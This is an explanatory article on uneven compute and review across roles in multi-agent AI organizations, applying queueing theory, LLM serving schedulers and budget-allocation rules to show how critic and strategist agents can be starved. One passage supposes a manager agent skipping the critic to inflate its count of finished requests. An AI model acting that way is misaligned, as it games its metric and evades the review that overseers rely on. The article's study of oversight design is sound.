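# Uneven compute and oversight across roles in AI agent organizations

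## How AI agent organizations divide work, compute and review

An AI organization is a group of AI agents that have different roles, communicate with one another and work toward a common goal. Many are structured like a company, with one agent to plan, one to assign tasks, several to do the work and one to check it. In *OrgAgent* (2026), which splits a group of agents into governance, execution and compliance, the company-style hierarchy generally outperformed both a flat team and a single agent, most clearly on two question-answering tests.

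Agents in an organization usually share one supply of compute, and only a few people, sometimes just one, review their work. How much compute or review each role gets may depend on a queue, a spending cap, a rule about when an agent wakes up, or a busy reviewer's habits. Engineers tend to choose these arrangements to keep a system fast and affordable. An arrangement that does both can still leave one role with far less compute or review than the organization's goal requires, even though nobody decided that it should. Whether this happens, and to which roles, matters beyond efficiency because experiments have found that organizations of agents can stray further from their intended aims than single agents do.

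### Agents and roles

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes an AI agent as a system that uses a language model to reason through problems, plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The AI company Anthropic has a shorter definition, quoted by the programmer Willison, that agents are language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads its instructions and a record of earlier steps, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result, and repeats the process until the task is done. Everything it reads at each step must fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

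A *role* is the job an agent gets from its instructions, its tools and its place in the hierarchy. Agents in different roles may run on the same model. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, trained a single model to play both an organizer and its workers. The two roles differ mainly in the actions they allow, since only the organizer can assign a sub-question or call for the answer. A few lines of text can also change a role considerably. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, a 2026 paired experiment, compared two teams whose worker roles had identical prompts, tools and models. The manager's instructions denied it any authority to reject work in one team and gave it "absolute authority" to send corrupted work back in the other.

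Names for the roles vary. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists leaders, workers, critics and a facilitator that governs the messages between them. Four roles matter most to how organizations divide compute and review. A *manager*, often called an orchestrator in software papers, splits a task, assigns the parts and collects the results. A *worker* carries out an assigned part. A *critic*, also called a reviewer or verifier, checks other agents' work. A *strategist* sets or revises long-range goals and plans but does not carry out tasks.

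### A task's path through an example company

A hypothetical company of seven agents and one person maintains appointment software for medical clinics. Its stated goal is software that the clinics can depend on for years. All seven agents send their requests to one shared model, which handles one at a time while the others wait.

| Role | Number | Job | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 1 | Rereads complaints, outage reports and the current plan, then revises the plan | Once a week, or after a serious outage |
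| Manager | 1 | Splits requests, assigns the parts, collects the results | On every request |
| Worker | 4 | Writes and tests code | Whenever the manager assigns something |
| Critic | 1 | Checks each change against the request and the company's goal | When a worker finishes |
| Human reviewer | 1 | Reads some of the changes and plans, and can reverse any of them | Up to 20 items a day |

Suppose a clinic wants patients to be able to move appointments by text message. The manager divides the job into reading the messages, changing the calendar and sending a confirmation, and gives each part to a different worker. The critic then reads the finished code and notices that two patients who text at the same moment can end up with the same slot. It sends the calendar code back, the worker fixes it, the critic approves it, and the manager combines the three parts.

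*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) calls this circuit the orchestrator-worker-critic triad and describes it as a de facto standard. The manager sees all the tasks, a worker sees only its own part, and the critic sees the worker's output next to a statement of the goal. The critic is a separate agent because models are biased when they grade their own work. The triad starts from a goal that somebody has already chosen, so it has no strategist. In the example company, the strategist works before the circuit begins and influences what the manager will ask for next month.

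Systems differ in how much a review constrains later work. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents OneManCompany, a framework in which the chief executive is the only human. (The paper uses "AI organisation" only for systems that also manage agents' hiring and replacement and improve with experience, a narrower sense than the usual one.) When an agent completes a task, dependent tasks cannot start until a supervising agent has reviewed and accepted the result. If the supervisor rejects it, the system divides the work differently, and after three rounds of review the matter goes to a higher supervisor. Each agent does one task at a time, taking ready tasks in order of arrival, and a project pauses once it exceeds its budget. In the flat team of *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, by contrast, the run ended as soon as the critic finished, so the team could not revise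 its work in response to the critic's findings.

### Compute and oversight

Compute and oversight both run short in a company like this. *Compute* is the model processing an agent gets, which can be measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), model calls, money or machine time. *Oversight* is the examination of an agent's work by a person or another agent with the power to correct it. By this definition, the flat team's manager provided no oversight, because it read each output but could only comment.

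An organization can buy more compute and use some of it to run critic agents that review other agents' work, but its human reviewer still has the same number of hours in a day. If the example company produces 60 items a day, its reviewer reads 20 of them, or a third. If the company doubles its machines and its output, the same person reads a sixth.

Compute and human review can also go to different roles. A worker may use most of the company's tokens on code that no person ever reads. The strategist may use little compute, but a mistake in its plan carries into every later task, so the plan is arguably most worth the reviewer's time. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes an arrangement in which people set the goals and review the output, while agents plan, write code and review changes, each on its own schedule. Between those two human steps, other agents do most of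 the checking.

### Four ways to short-change a role

Role neglect means that a role gets less compute, context or attention than the organization's goal requires, for reasons unrelated to the role's value. This can happen at four points, and a measure that detects it at one will often miss it at another.

A role can go unused if nothing triggers it. Suppose the example company lets its strategist run only when no other request is waiting. The workers always have requests waiting, so the strategist never runs and January's plan is still in force in June. A natural way to measure this is to compare the role's share of activations (the times it runs) with a reference share. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated software company over a simulated year. An expert set the share of tasks that each of 11 worker roles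 should carry out, such as 15% for the product manager and 5% for the quality-assurance engineer, who tests the software. With weaker language models, some roles repeatedly took tasks while others hardly ran, although the system allowed tasks to be spread more widely.

Zhu and colleagues summarize the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which in its usual form is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

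where $p_i$ is the observed share of role $i$ and $q_i$ its reference share. One number for the whole company can hide who lost out. By this formula, a company that never called its quality-assurance engineer, and kept every other role in proportion, would score about 0.051. So would a company that merely gave its marketing specialist 27.5% of the tasks instead of 15%. Dividing each role's observed share by its reference share is cruder and more useful here, because a role that never runs shows up as a zero. The reference itself is a judgment: Zhu and colleagues offer theirs as one realistic configuration and make no claim that it is correct for companies in general.

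A model call can come too late, as when the critic reads a calendar change a week after the clinics began to use it. This delay can be measured as waiting time, from the moment a role's input is ready to the moment the role starts. Some waiting is built into the work. In the system of Chi and colleagues, an organizer that asks for a worker's answer pauses until the answer arrives. They count the shortest possible chain of such steps, leaving out delays from hardware and software. For a company with one busy model, clock time is a better measure, since much of the critic's delay may be time in the queue, for which queueing theory has formulas. An average wait can still mislead, because ten minutes is negligible for a weekly plan but far too long for a check on a release that goes out in five. It therefore helps to count how many reviews began before the decision that depended on them.

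*The call comes with too little budget or context.* According to Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool Claude Code, subagents return summarized results to the main agent, which reduces token use. If the example company's manager passed only such a summary to the critic, the critic would be checking a description of the code. Budget and context can be measured in tokens or money per call, counting the tokens a role reads separately from those it writes. A large count does not prove that a role got what it needed, since a critic can read the same file six times and never see the clinic's request. In *Tokenomics*, Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026) logged 30 programming tasks in ChatDev, a simulated software company, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the model for every agent. Input made up 53.9% of all tokens, which they attributed to agents passing large contexts back and forth.

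Other agents may ignore a role's output. Uptake measures the share of that output that changes what other agents do. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs on 4,181 competition mathematics problems: a pipeline of planner, executor and reviewer, and an open discussion among three peers who all had to approve an answer. The pipeline's reviewer was more precise, with 86% of its warnings pointing to a real error, compared with 64% in the discussion. But when a critique was useful, the next answer changed only 33.6% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% in the discussion. The pipeline had plenty of compute, using about 400,000 tokens per problem, compared with 48,000 for a single agent with repeated attempts.

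The two designs differ in several ways, so no single cause of the gap has been proven. Yang and colleagues also tested a variant of the pipeline that required the executor to acknowledge each critique, and uptake fell to 17.5%. Logged acknowledgements are therefore not evidence that the executor acted on the critiques. More uptake is not always better. When the reviewer wrongly flagged a correct answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92% of the time and the discussion only 71%. Yang and colleagues could separate good critiques from bad because the problems have known answers, but a strategist's advice has no answer key, so its uptake is harder to judge.

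### When a small share is sensible

Giving a role little compute can be the right decision. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) compared two automated code reviewers and found that the simpler one, C-ChatGPT, used far fewer tokens than Hydra Reviewer and did as well or better. Running some roles more often than others can also be intentional. In *A Safety-Aware Role-Orchestrated Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Behavioral Health Communication Simulation* (2026), two supervisory agents ran 1,370 times each, once per dialogue turn, while a planner ran only when needed.

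Giving a role few resources is neglect rather than thrift if the organization's goal would be better served by giving it more. Intent alone does not settle whether that is so, but budget theory offers a rule for judging it. Roitman's running example is a team of agents that watches patients' glucose readings and skips its safety critic whenever the monitoring agent reports a low alert level or none. This saves time and is sensible as long as the monitor seldom misses a dangerous reading. When the monitor does miss one, the critic is skipped just when a second look might have helped, and the average resource use looks no different.

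An organization can test whether its critic needs to see the full code. The example company could give the critic the full code for a random half of the changes and a summary for the rest, take the extra tokens out of the workers' budget, and compare the number of outages that follow from each half. If the numbers do not differ, the summary was enough.

### Why critics and strategists are the suspects

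The hypothesis is that critics and strategists end up short of compute more often than workers do. One reason is that their work is intermittent, so a strategist's missed weekly turn is harder to notice than a worker's absence, which stops a task. Their work also tends to involve long inputs or outputs. In the ChatDev logs, input accounted for 51.4% of the tokens in code review and 6.9% in initial coding. *LoLBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on large software systems, found that verification took 26.4% of the fresh input tokens (those not already stored from earlier calls) and editing took 19.8%. A cap on the length of each call, or a scheduler (the rule that decides which waiting request runs next) that favors short jobs, would affect this work most. Finally, neither role usually produces the deliverable. The clinic receives code, so a manager judged on the number of finished requests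 can raise that number by skipping the critic.

The hypothesis is plausible, but some evidence already points the other way. Salim and Khatoonabadi found that code review consumed 59.4% of ChatDev's tokens on average, while initial coding consumed only 8.6%. The critic's own share is smaller than 59.4% by an unknown amount, because a programmer agent also rewrites the code during review, but the phase as a whole does not seem short of tokens. Testing was less consistent, since the agents decided which phases to run and ran testing in 12 of the 30 tasks. The hypothesis could therefore be wrong about how many tokens critics get but still be right about how often they are activated or how much of their feedback is used.

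The same logs are less informative about strategists. Design took only 2.4% of the tokens, but the tasks were small programs such as a chess game, and the design phase had only to analyze the request and choose a programming language. The projects also ended too soon for any plan to become outdated, which is when a strategist is most useful.

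## Queueing theory: why low-priority roles wait longest

Token logs like ChatDev's record how much compute each phase used, but not how long a critic's request waited while the shared model served other agents. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts that wait from a few quantities. The *arrival rate* is the average number of requests per minute, and the *service time* is how long the model works on one request. Their product is *utilization*, the fraction of time the model is busy. For example, if 0.9 requests arrive per minute and each takes one minute, the model is busy 90% of the time. Requests can still wait when utilization is below 100%, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer than others.

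### The wait at each priority level

Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, derived the average wait at each priority level for a single server, with messages on a crowded communication channel as his example. The rule is non-preemptive, meaning that the server finishes the request in progress and then takes the next one from the highest class with any waiting. In the notation of Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, the average wait of class $k$ is

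$$W_k = \frac{R}{(1-s_{k-1})(1-s_k)},$$

where $s_k$ is the combined utilization of classes 1 to $k$ (class 1 goes first, and $s_0 = 0$). $R$ is the mean residual service time, the average time still needed for the request in progress when a new one arrives. For random arrivals it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i E[S_i^2]$, where $\lambda_i$ is the arrival rate of class $i$ and $S_i$ its service time. Because service times enter as squares, a few very long requests lengthen everybody's wait.

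Suppose the example company's model takes one minute per request on average, with exponentially distributed times (many short, a few long). Workers send 0.7 requests a minute, the critic sends 0.2, and workers always go first. $R$ then comes to 0.9 minutes, and

$$W_{\text{worker}} = \frac{0.9}{1-0.7} = 3, \qquad W_{\text{critic}} = \frac{0.9}{(1-0.7)(1-0.9)} = 30.$$

Under first-come-first-served, both would wait 9 minutes.

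The derivation in Virtamo also shows what makes up the critic's 30-minute wait. On average, the critic's request waits 0.9 minutes for the model to finish the request in progress, 2.1 minutes for worker requests already in line and 6 minutes for earlier critic requests. The other 21 minutes are spent waiting for worker requests that arrive later but are served first.

If the workers raise their rate from 0.7 to 0.78 requests a minute, their own wait grows from 3 minutes to about 4.5, while the critic's grows from 30 minutes to about 223. An engineer who monitors only the workers' response times would see only the small increase.

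That calculation holds the number of reviews fixed. If reviews grow with the work, at the original two for every seven worker requests, total utilization passes 1, the formula no longer applies, and the queues of the lower classes grow without bound. For instance, with 0.85 worker requests and 0.2 critic requests a minute, the model can process only 0.15 critic requests a minute. The critic's backlog then grows by 72 requests a day, while workers still wait less than seven minutes.

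A strategist ranked below both roles would wait even longer than the critic. If it calls so rarely that it adds negligible load, each call waits 90 minutes on average at the original rates and about 41 hours when workers send 0.78 requests a minute. Forty-one hours is a long delay even for a weekly plan, especially one that takes several calls.

### What a repair costs

Changing the order of service can shorten the critic's wait only by lengthening the workers'. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that the sum of the classes' average waits, each multiplied by the class's utilization, is the same for every order of service in a broad family:

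$$\sum_k \rho_k W_k = \frac{\rho R}{1-\rho},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the utilization of class $k$ and $\rho$ the total. In the example the right-hand side is 8.1. With workers first, the left-hand side is 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 30 = 8.1, and under first-come-first-served it is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

Dijkstra (1982), in *On Kleinrock's Theorem*, gave a short proof for a single server. When two consecutive requests swap places, the one that moves back waits longer by the other's service time, and the one that moves forward waits less by the service time of the one it passed. These changes cancel when each is weighted by the service time of the request it affects. Any order can be reached by such swaps, so the weighted total wait is the same for every order.

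Under this law, each minute cut from the critic's average wait adds 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29 minutes, to the workers'. Switching from workers-first to first-come-first-served shortens the critic's average wait by 21 minutes and lengthens the workers' by 6.

*Aging* is a compromise in which a request's priority rises as it waits. *Time Dependent Priority Queues* (Kleinrock and Finkelstein, 1967) analyzes a family of such rules, with fixed priority at one extreme and first-come-first-served at the other. The table applies the paper's two-class formulas to the example, with a critic's request gaining priority half as fast as a worker's. All waits are averages in minutes.

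| Order of service | Workers, at 0.7 requests a minute | Critic | Workers, at 0.78 requests a minute | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers first | 3 | 30 | 4.5 | 223 |
| Aging, critic at half speed | 7.6 | 13.8 | 41 | 80 |
| First-come-first-served | 9 | 9 | 49 | 49 |
| Critic first | 11.3 | 1.1 | 61 | 1.2 |

At the lower load, putting the critic first adds little to the workers' wait because the critic makes up a small part of the traffic. Workers wait 11.3 minutes, compared with 9 under first-come-first-served. At the higher load, workers wait at least nine times as long under any alternative as they do under workers-first, so a manager judged on speed would have a strong reason to go back to putting workers first.

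Both roles wait less only if the total shrinks, which requires a faster model, fewer requests or more uniform request lengths. If every request took exactly one minute, all the waits in the table would halve. If the model ran twice as fast and requests still arrived at 0.7 and 0.2 a minute, it would be idle more than half the time, so low priority would do little harm. Even with workers first, workers would wait 21 seconds and the critic 38.

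### Gates, advisory reviews and agents that wait for replies

A 30-minute wait has opposite effects depending on whether work can continue without the review. In OneManCompany, dependent tasks wait until the review is done. If each critic request is one review, an average of 0.2 per minute × 30 minutes = 6 changes are waiting at any time, and about 45 at the higher load. The clinics get their software late, but all of it has been reviewed, and the backlog is easy to see.

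If review is advisory, the same delay does not make unfinished work pile up. Suppose the company releases each change ten minutes after the worker finishes it, reviewed or not. The average review begins 20 minutes after release, or about three and a half hours at the higher load. Output looks healthy at both loads. The company's stated goal is still dependable software, but what it releases depends almost entirely on the workers, whose target is to complete the request.

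The formulas assume that new requests arrive at the same rate however quickly the server handles earlier ones. Dijkstra lists this among the conditions for the conservation law, but agents often break it, because an agent working in a loop sends its next request only after reading the last reply. Four such agents can have at most four requests in the system, so their queue cannot grow without limit.

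The critic can still starve if workers send requests too quickly. Suppose each worker pauses between receiving a reply and sending its next request, perhaps to run tests, and the critic always has reviews waiting. If the pauses average four minutes (exponentially distributed, like the service times), the model could handle about 23 reviews an hour, well above the 12 the critic needs. If they average one minute, it could handle about 3. If workers don't pause, one of their requests is always waiting and the critic never runs.

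A gate partly corrects this, because workers that have to wait for a verdict stop sending requests and leave the model free for the critic. Advisory review doesn't make workers wait, so it lacks this correction. A faster system can also receive more requests. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Autellix*, replayed chatbot conversations for an hour and found that a faster scheduler had about ten more calls in progress at a time than first-come-first-served, because quicker replies led to quicker follow-up requests. Additional worker requests would therefore use some of the time that a faster model frees up.

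### How model servers order requests

Software that runs language models for many users processes requests in batches, whereas the textbook queue serves them one at a time. Dijkstra showed that the conservation law can fail when there is more than one server. Suppose three requests that need 1, 1 and 2 minutes reach two servers together. The total waiting time, weighted by how long each request takes to process, is 2 if the long request waits and 1 if a short one does. The law is therefore only approximate for a real model server.

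*First-come-first-served* is the default in vLLM, a widely used serving system. Its main weakness is *head-of-line blocking*, in which a few long requests at the front delay many short ones behind them. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with four programs, where a program is the whole series of model calls that carries out one task. Two long programs and two short ones arrive together at a server that can run two calls at a time. The calls wait a total of 18 time steps, mostly because the long calls start first.

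*Shortest-job-first* removes that blocking by serving the shortest request next. *Machine Repair as a Priority Waiting-Line Problem* (1956) applied Cobham's result to a workshop that does the quickest repairs first. This order gives the lowest average wait over all requests, but it can make one role wait longer. Suppose the critic's calls take three minutes instead of one and arrive a third as often, so that utilization stays at 90%. Under first-come-first-served, every role waits 13 minutes. Putting the workers' shorter calls first cuts the average over all requests to 7.7 minutes but raises the critic's wait to 43. A benchmark that reports only the average would show a large improvement and omit the critic's longer wait.

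Language models make scheduling harder because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. A *multilevel feedback queue* works without predicting the length. Every new call enters the top queue with a fixed allowance of processing. A call that uses up its allowance drops to a lower queue, which the server processes only when the higher queues leave room. Long calls therefore end up in lower queues than short ones.

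A feedback queue works for single calls but can fail for agents, because each new call from a long program starts again at the highest priority. In the four-program illustration, it also produced a total wait of 18 steps. Autellix instead ranks each arriving call by how much processing its program's earlier calls have received. The larger that total, the lower the queue the call enters. For programs with parallel branches, Autellix uses the longest chain of dependent calls observed so far. Ranking by program reduces the total wait in the illustration to 12 steps.

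On chatbot, tool-use and search tasks, Autellix handled 4 to 15 times as many programs as plain vLLM at the same latency. Much of that gap arose because plain vLLM did not reuse stored computation. Compared with a version of vLLM that had this feature and other optimizations, Autellix handled up to 2 times as many programs on uniform workloads and 4 times as many on a mixed one. To prevent starvation, Autellix moves a call to the top queue once its program's total waiting time, divided by its total processing time, passes a threshold. In seven of eight comparisons, the slowest programs also finished sooner under Autellix than under the alternatives. The ordinary feedback queue did worse for the slowest programs, leaving them with long delays on chatbot conversations even though it improved the average.

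*Chimera* (Ni, Hua and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text a whole workflow has left to write, including in later stages, and serves the workflow with the least remaining first. In tests, applying shortest-job-first to single calls cut queueing time by 26–48% compared with first-come-first-served, and ranking by the whole workflow cut it by a further 15–34%. Chimera also chooses among models of different sizes. Compared with other serving systems, it reduced latency by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. It also raised task scores by 8.0 to 9.5 percentage points on average, because it sent tasks to models more likely to solve them. If the server passes over a request more than a set number of times in a row, that request temporarily goes ahead of all ordinary ones.

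Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Astraea*, combine a feedback queue with predictions. Astraea promotes a request that pauses early for an outside tool and demotes one that needs heavy computation. Within each queue it ranks requests by

$$\frac{\text{waiting time} + \text{service time}}{\text{service time}},$$

which is a form of aging. A one-minute call reaches a score of 4 after three minutes, and a ten-minute call after thirty. Requests stuck in the lowest queue jump to the top once this ratio passes a limit. Average completion time fell by up to 25.5%. Its tests used the true length of each answer in place of a prediction, so a deployed version would probably gain less.

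### Fair shares and deadlines

Fair-share schedulers aim to give each job about as much service as an equal division of the machine would provide, rather than to minimize the average wait. Keeping the shares equal at every moment makes all the jobs run slowly. *Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses equal sharing only to decide the order. It calculates when each job would finish if all jobs shared the server's memory equally, then gives jobs as much of the machine as they can use, in that order. For two document-merging jobs, this cut the average completion time from 210 seconds to 166 without delaying either.

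The calculation uses a clock called virtual time, which advances more slowly when more jobs are active. On arrival, a job receives the finishing time

$$F = V + C,$$

where $V$ is the current virtual time and $C$ the job's predicted cost. A large job gets a late finishing time, so small newcomers can overtake it at first. But $V$ keeps rising, and eventually even the smallest newcomer gets a later finishing time than the large job. Yang and colleagues proved that no job finishes more than a constant amount of time later than it would under ideal equal sharing.

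In a test with 300 jobs, Justitia improved average completion time by 57.5% over VTC, an earlier fair-share scheduler. 92% of the jobs finished no later than they would have under VTC, and the worst delay was 26%. In another test, the team submitted one large summarization job, followed by one small job per second. Under a rule that favored the job with the least work remaining, the large job's completion time kept growing as more small jobs arrived, while under Justitia the delay levelled off. Of these experiments, this one shows most directly that a scheduler tuned for speed can starve long jobs, and that a different rule can prevent this with little loss of average speed.

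*HEXAGENT* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents HexAGenT, a scheduler that ranks calls by deadline. It estimates how long a workflow would take with the machines to itself, and gives priority to calls whose workflows are most at risk of exceeding a set multiple of that time. On a tool-use workload with a Qwen model, for 95% of workflows to finish within the limit, the multiple had to be 21.1 when the server took calls in order of arrival, 9.6 when it took them in order of their workflow's arrival, and 8.4 under HexAGenT. Across the main tests, HexAGenT lowered the required multiple by an average of 20.1% when 95% of workflows had to finish within the limit, and by 33.0% when 99% did.

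In *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2025) proved that a scheduler achieves the highest possible throughput, or rate of completed work, on one server if it fills every batch whenever enough work is waiting. The result holds when several classes of request, such as "Generate" and "Verify", share the server and when tasks loop back for revision. The proof for several classes also assumes a limit on overtaking, which a strict workers-first rule lacks. Under this limit, the server may not work on a request's answer while another request that arrived more than a fixed number of places earlier gets no processing. The researchers call this condition mild, arguing that no practical system would let a request wait indefinitely.

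High throughput is a poor indicator of who waits. In the example company, workers-first and first-come-first-served scheduling both complete 0.9 requests a minute, but the critic waits 30 minutes under workers-first and 9 minutes under first-come-first-served.

With several servers, a poor priority rule can also reduce throughput. Dai and colleagues simulated two servers at 90% utilization. Product searches needed a short step on server 1 and then a long one on server 2, while customer complaints needed a short step on server 2 and then a long one on server 1. Each server gave priority to the long second steps. While server 1 worked through long complaint steps, it started no new searches, so server 2 ran out of long search steps and sent over more complaints. When server 1 finally turned to the searches, it sent server 2 a large batch of long steps, and server 2 stopped starting new complaints.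 The backlog grew without bound until the priorities were reversed. A company that runs workers and critics on separate models and passes tasks in both directions could have the same problem, even if each model has enough capacity for its average load.

### From long jobs to critics

These schedulers rank calls, programs or workflows, and none gives priority to a role as such. Chimera comes closest because it records whether a stage belongs to a planner, coder or verifier, but it uses that only to predict length. The experiments provide good evidence that long jobs can starve, but none reported waiting times by role. The claim that critics starve is therefore an inference, and whether it holds depends on how a given scheduler measures a job.

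The same review can count as a short job in one system and a long job in another, depending on how each measures size. Suppose a critic reads 20,000 tokens of code and writes a 500-token verdict, while a worker reads 2,000 tokens and writes 2,000. Chimera measures calls by output, so the critic's call is a quarter as long as the worker's. Justitia measures the memory a call occupies over time, which is $pd + d^2/2$ for $p$ input tokens and $d$ output tokens. By that measure, the critic's call uses about 10.1 million units and the worker's uses 6 million.

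The position of a call within its task matters just as much, as the rules of each system imply:

| System | A critic's call ranks high if | It ranks low if |
|---|---|---|
| Autellix | The critic runs as a separate, short program | It comes late in a long program |
| Chimera | It is the last stage and little text remains to be written | Long revisions will follow |
| Justitia | The whole job is small | The job includes long inputs and outputs |
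| Astraea | It pauses early to use a tool, such as a test runner | It reads and writes at length without a tool |
| HexAGenT | Its workflow is close to missing the deadline | Its workflow has time to spare |

A critic that gives a brief final verdict would get high priority under Chimera. Under Autellix, the same call could rank near the bottom because the processing that workers used earlier in the program counts against it. Registering the critic as a separate program would reverse that, though an engineer might do so for unrelated reasons. Astraea would tend to delay a strategist that reads months of complaints and writes a long plan without using tools.

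The inference also requires that the critic share a busy model with the workers, because priority makes little difference on a model that is lightly used or reserved for reviews. Worker requests must keep arriving while the critic waits, which is more likely when review is advisory and workers pause little between calls. Finally, the critic's request must reach the queue, which in agent-company software depends on timers and ticket rules.

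Finally, any limit on waiting must be too loose for the decision at hand. Autellix, Chimera, Astraea and Justitia all prevent indefinite waiting, so under these systems a critic is more likely to run late than never to run. But their limits depend on the amount of processing, the number of times the server has passed over a request, or the time a fair share would take, and not on when somebody will act on the result. If Autellix's threshold were set at 3, a program that had used ten minutes of processing could wait 30 minutes in total before promotion, which is too late for a release due in five minutes. HexAGenT uses deadlines, but they apply to the whole workflow. If an advisory review runs as a separate workflow, its deadline is based on how long the review would take alone, not the release time.

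## Budget theory and tests: when a role should get little compute

A critic whose requests go to the front of the queue may still have too few tokens to read the code. Waiting times do not show how much compute a role can use once its turn comes. Economics offers a standard for telling whether a small budget is neglect or thrift. An organization neglects a role if it could improve its results by moving a dollar to that role from another.

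### The first-dollar test

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, turned this standard into a procedure for dividing a fixed budget among the phases of an agent pipeline, such as planning, coding and review. They assume that spending $x$ dollars on a phase contributes

$$f(x) = a\,(1-e^{-bx})$$

to the quality of the result. The *ceiling* $a$ is the most the phase could contribute with unlimited money. The other number, $b$, measures how quickly it gets there: a phase reaches half its ceiling after about $0.69/b$ dollars. The marginal return, or quality gained per extra dollar, is $ab\,e^{-bx}$. It starts at $ab$ and falls as spending grows.

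In the additive version of the rule, total quality is the sum of the phases' contributions. If one phase offered a higher marginal return than another, moving a cent to it would raise the total. At the best split, therefore, every phase that gets money has the same marginal return. Economists call this common value the *shadow price* of the budget, because it is also the quality that one more dollar would buy. Writing it as $\lambda$ (here a price, not an arrival rate) and solving $ab\,e^{-bx} = \lambda$ gives

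$$x = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{ab}{\lambda}\right).$$

A phase should get nothing when $ab$ is below $\lambda$, because even its first dollar would achieve less there than elsewhere. To find $\lambda$, a program tries a value, raises it if the phases' shares add up to more than the budget, and lowers it if they add up to less. A tighter budget raises the shadow price $\lambda$, so more phases get nothing.

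In an example pipeline with three roles and $b$ measured per dollar, the planner has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 4$, the worker has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 2$, and the critic has $a = 0.6$ and $b = 1$. Their first-dollar returns are 2.0, 1.8 and 0.6. With a budget of $0.50, the shadow price is 0.96 and the critic gets nothing. The critic starts to receive money once the budget passes $0.85. At $1.00, the shadow price falls to 0.55 and the critic gets about $0.09.

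The additive version treats the phases as independent, but in many pipelines bad work in one phase spoils the whole result. For these, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen multiply the phases' contributions instead. Each phase passes on a fraction $1 - ae^{-bx}$ of the quality, so a phase with no money still passes on $1-a$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the same reasoning then gives a different condition for zero funding:

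$$\frac{ab}{1-a} < \lambda.$$

| Budget | Rule | Planner | Worker | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | Additive | $0.18 | $0.32 | $0 |
| $0.50 | Multiplicative | $0.14 | $0.36 | $0 |
| $1.00 | Additive | $0.32 | $0.59 | $0.09 |
| $1.00 | Multiplicative | $0.25 | $0.53 | $0.23 |

Under the multiplicative rule, the critic starts to receive money when the total budget reaches $0.52 instead of $0.85, and it gets more than twice as much from a $1 budget. (Amounts are rounded to the nearest cent.)

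Dividing by $1-a$ favors phases with a high ceiling over those with a low one. Suppose the pipeline adds a style checker with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 10$, which does a small job cheaply. Its first-dollar return is 1.0, so the additive rule funds it before the critic. The multiplicative rule funds the critic first, with a return of 1.5 against the style checker's 1.1, because leaving out the critic can reduce quality by 60%, while leaving out the style checker reduces it by at most 10%. The multiplicative version seems more accurate for appointment software, where one uncaught error can double-book patients however good the rest of the code is.

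### When thrift turns into neglect

This analysis depends on knowing $a$ and $b$. Suppose a manager believes the critic's numbers above and gives the critic nothing from a budget of $0.50. If the numbers are right, zero is the best amount under the additive rule. But if the critic finds errors three times as fast, with $b = 3$, its first dollar is worth 1.8 and the best split would give it about $0.15. Leaving it out then loses 8% of the achievable quality. The manager can't tell these cases apart from the spending log, which records zero for the critic in both.

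Small mistakes near the threshold do little harm. Suppose a manager with $1.00 to spend estimates the critic's ceiling at 0.48 when it is actually 0.6. The critic gets nothing when it should get $0.09, and total quality falls by less than half a percent. A large underestimate does more harm, and it may also last longer, because a critic that never runs produces no evidence that the estimate was wrong.

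One likely source of large underestimates is how a company measures quality. If it counts only finished requests, the critic's measured $a$ is close to zero, and the rule correctly gives the critic no money for that target. The error is in what the curves measure, so better arithmetic cannot fix it.

Budgets often apply to one request at a time, which creates a further problem for strategists. Suppose a dollar spent on revising the long-term plan improves each request by 0.02. That is far below the shadow price of 0.96, so a per-request budget would never fund the revision. If the plan guides 100 requests, the same dollar is worth 2.0, more than the worker's first dollar. A strategist therefore needs its own budget, set over the period that its plan covers.

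### What happened when a model divided the money

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested their rules on 150 coding-interview problems. The pipeline planned, broke the plan into subtasks, wrote the code and then refined it in up to three rounds of review and revision. GPT-4o, the stronger model, handled refinement, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini did the rest. To get the curves, they asked GPT-4o to estimate each phase's ceiling and how many tokens the phase needs to reach about 50% and 90% of its potential. For comparison, they had GPT-4o divide the budget itself.

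With half the money the unlimited pipeline spends, the multiplicative rule kept 94.4% of that pipeline's quality, the additive rule kept 92.0%, and the model's own division of the budget kept 88.1%. The gap came from the medium and hard problems. All three methods did about equally well on the easy ones.

The model's own split hardly changed with the task or the budget, as the average shares show:

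| Problems and budget | Who divides the money | Plan | Subtasks | Code | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and hard, 50% of usual cost | The model | 11.9% | 12.3% | 25.2% | 50.6% |
| | Additive rule | 8.7% | 10.8% | 19.8% | 60.7% |
| | Multiplicative rule | 9.9% | 8.3% | 16.2% | 65.7% |
| Easy, 30% of usual cost | The model | 12.3% | 14.2% | 26.2% | 47.3% |
| | Additive rule | 22.4% | 26.4% | 40.4% | 10.7% |
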